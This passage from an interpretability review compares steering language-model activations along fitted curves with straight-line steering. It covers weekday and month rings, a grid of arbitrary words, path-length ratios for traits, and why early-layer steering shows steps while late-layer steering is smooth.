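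| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Deviation, curved steering | Deviation, straight steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Curved steering moved probability from each value to the next, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Straight steering made it jump between non-adjacent values, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens became more likely than any of the possible answers. In the interactive weekday demonstration in Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, the straight path leads the model to predict tokens that are not days.

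The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the activation curve matched these activations with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24. The search was limited to 32 of the 64 principal components in which they had fitted the activation curve, so it could not have found a very different solution outside those 32.

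The researchers also tested an arrangement that the model could not have learned in training. They assigned arbitrary words to the cells of a five-by-five grid and wrote prompts that listed the words along random walks between neighbouring cells. The model's activations came to form a curved sheet with the layout of the grid. Steering along one axis of the sheet changed the predicted row or column with little effect on the other, while steering in a straight line again produced jumps.

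These results show that a straight line between distant values is a poor way to steer, but they are weaker evidence that the model uses a continuous curve. The fitted path from Monday to Thursday passes through the centroids for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the model should predict those days along the way regardless of what lies between the centroids. A chain of short straight lines from each day to the next would pass through the same centroids. The standard for natural outputs has a similar weakness, because Goodfire describes the model's actual outputs for weekdays as seven clusters, and the output curve between them is an interpolation.

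### Measuring the departure from a straight line

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) compared the straight-line distance between two activations with the length of the shortest path that stays near the data. The ratio of path length to straight-line distance is always 1 on a flat surface and 1.57 between the ends of a half circle. The researchers estimated this ratio for 500 random pairs of activations related to traits such as power-seeking and self-awareness. To find the paths, they trained several autoencoders to describe each set of activations with a few coordinates. Many ratios were well above 1, and the typical ratio differed between traits.

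The ratios depend on more than curvature. Raval and colleagues define the straight-line distance in the autoencoders' compressed coordinates, whose scale may differ from that of the activations, so even a flat sheet could have a ratio other than 1. Their method is also designed to lengthen paths through regions where the autoencoders disagree.

They then steered two small models along curved paths and compared this with straight steering, testing eight traits in each model. Curved steering had the stronger effect in ten of the 16 comparisons and straight steering in five, with one tie. Some differences were large, in both directions. In Phi-3.5-mini, curved steering raised the probability of a corrigible answer, one that accepts human correction, by 93.4 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for straight steering. In Llama-3.2-1B, straight steering raised a score for rudeness by 85.7 points,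 compared with 26.1 for curved steering. Unlike the days of the week, these traits have no ordered values, so the experiments could not test whether the output passes through intermediate values in order.

### The weekday circle

The main dispute about what lies between values concerns the weekday circle that Engels and colleagues found. To test whether models use the circle, they asked questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has weekday and month circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so having a circle is not enough to do the task.

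In Mistral and Llama, the researchers moved the activation at the starting day or month to another point on the circle. They set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts, so the model could not recover the original value from a second copy. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, so the plane contains enough information for the model to identify the starting day or month.

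They also moved Mistral's activations to points inside and outside the circle. The model's answer depended mainly on the point's angle, not its distance from the centre. Either a continuous ring or seven separate directions leading out from the centre would produce this result. The test cannot distinguish between them because it recorded only the highest-scoring day, which changes abruptly even when the scores change gradually.

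Engels and colleagues saw no activations between neighbouring days in their first plots, so they tried phrases such as "very late on Monday". In Mistral, these phrases moved the activation slightly towards the next day, which they took as evidence that the circle represents time continuously.

### Between Monday and Tuesday

Gupta and colleagues, who found that phrases unrelated to time caused similar shifts, also tested whether the shifts affect the model's predictions about time. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the weekday activation halfway to a neighbouring day along the ring. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. When they instead moved the activation the same distance along the direction that separates early from late, with that direction's component along the ring removed, the prediction changed by 1.1 to 1.8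 hours. So the model represents the time of day at that token, but not as a position between weekdays.

The points in between could also represent the model's uncertainty. If a prompt leaves open whether a flight leaves on Monday or Wednesday, the activation might lie near Tuesday on the ring, or it might stay on the spoke for Monday or Wednesday but move closer to the centre. To test this, the researchers wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of preference between two days. They read the layer-28 activation at the full stop.

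The activations moved along the spokes. When the prompt favoured neither day, they were 21 to 27 percent closer to the centre than when it stated one day with certainty, but their angle from the nearest spoke hardly changed. When the prompt favoured the other day, 76 to 95 percent of the activations lay on that day's spoke. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern. Averaging all the activations for a prompt that favoured neither day would have hidden this pattern, because the average of two clusters can fall in the empty space between them.

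The evidence is clearest for days two or three apart. For neighbouring days, the two clusters were too close to separate cleanly, and those pairs are the most direct test of a continuous ring. The full stop is also not the best place to look for the ring, because in web text the ring's radius at tokens after the weekday shrank to roughly a tenth of its size at the weekday itself.

In web text, activations at the weekday token form seven distinct clusters only after a correction for context. Without it, activations for the same day were scattered by about 0.65 of the ring's radius, enough to fill much of the space between days. The researchers ended each excerpt with each of the seven weekdays in turn and subtracted the average of the seven activations, which reduced the scatter to 0.23. This subtraction removes a shift shared by all seven days but not a rotation around the ring, so the surrounding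 text had moved the whole arrangement rather than individual days along the arcs.

### Smooth steering in late layers, steps in early ones

Gupta and colleagues also fitted a ring the way Wurgaft and colleagues did and moved activations around it at a constant speed. In layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, the model's output hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. In layer 28, it changed much more smoothly.

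To measure these steps, they made tiny movements along the ring in layer 2 and recorded the effect on a late layer. In Llama, the effect was 3.7 times as large between days as at the days themselves. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral-7B and 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. For movements in all directions combined, the ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01, so GPT-2 XL shows the pattern only along the ring. Earlier studies found that models are less sensitive to small changes around activations that occur naturally. By that measure, the seven days would be the natural states, but Gupta and colleagues caution that low sensitivity may not identify such states reliably.

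The smooth and step-like results are compatible because they come from different layers and tokens. Wurgaft and colleagues steered the answer at the end of the prompt, close to the output. Blending two days' activations there can blend their probabilities, even if the model never produces the blended activation itself. When the steering happens in an early layer, many later layers can still move the blended activation towards one day or the other. Using Wurgaft and colleagues' arithmetic questions, Gupta and colleagues again found steps when they steered the starting day in layer 2, and a smooth change when they steered the answer in layer 28.

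For weekdays, seven separate directions therefore fit the evidence better than a continuous ring. The evidence for a ring would be stronger if ordinary prompts produced activations halfway between neighbouring days, and if moving other activations to those points in an early layer made the model behave as it does on those prompts. Researchers could also compare moving activations along the fitted curve with moving them along straight lines between neighbouring days' centroids. If the model uses the curve's bend between days, moving along the curve should produce more natural outputs.

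The result may not extend to other quantities. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays are especially likely to look discrete because there are only seven. The means in *The Shape of Beliefs* would be a better test of continuity, because a list of numbers can have any mean. Researchers could steer an early layer to a mean of 325, between the fitted points for 300 and 350, and compare the result with real lists with that mean. If the real activations lie at the same place on the curve and the output changes steadily around it, the curve is continuous there. If the output stays flat and then jumps, the model is more likely to use separate states.

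### Moving an answer the model has already computed

Even perfectly smooth steering would not show that the model computes by moving along the curve. Once an answer is present near the output, later layers will respond to a change in that answer no matter how the model computed it. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, the model Wurgaft and colleagues steered, answers such month and weekday questions by base-10 addition in layer 18. Steering in layer 28 therefore changes an answer the model has already computed.

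The steering experiments of Gupta and colleagues fit this order of events. Moving the starting day produced the intended answer about 70 percent of the time up to layer 14, but never by layer 22. Moving the answer did not work until layer 18, and by layer 31 it worked 83 percent of the time.

Wurgaft and colleagues leave steering intermediate quantities to future work. To show that a model itself moves along a curve, researchers would have to find a component that does this on ordinary inputs. For example, the boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku rotate the character-count curve to match the line width. Researchers could change the angle of that rotation and check whether the model breaks lines earlier or later by the predicted number of characters.
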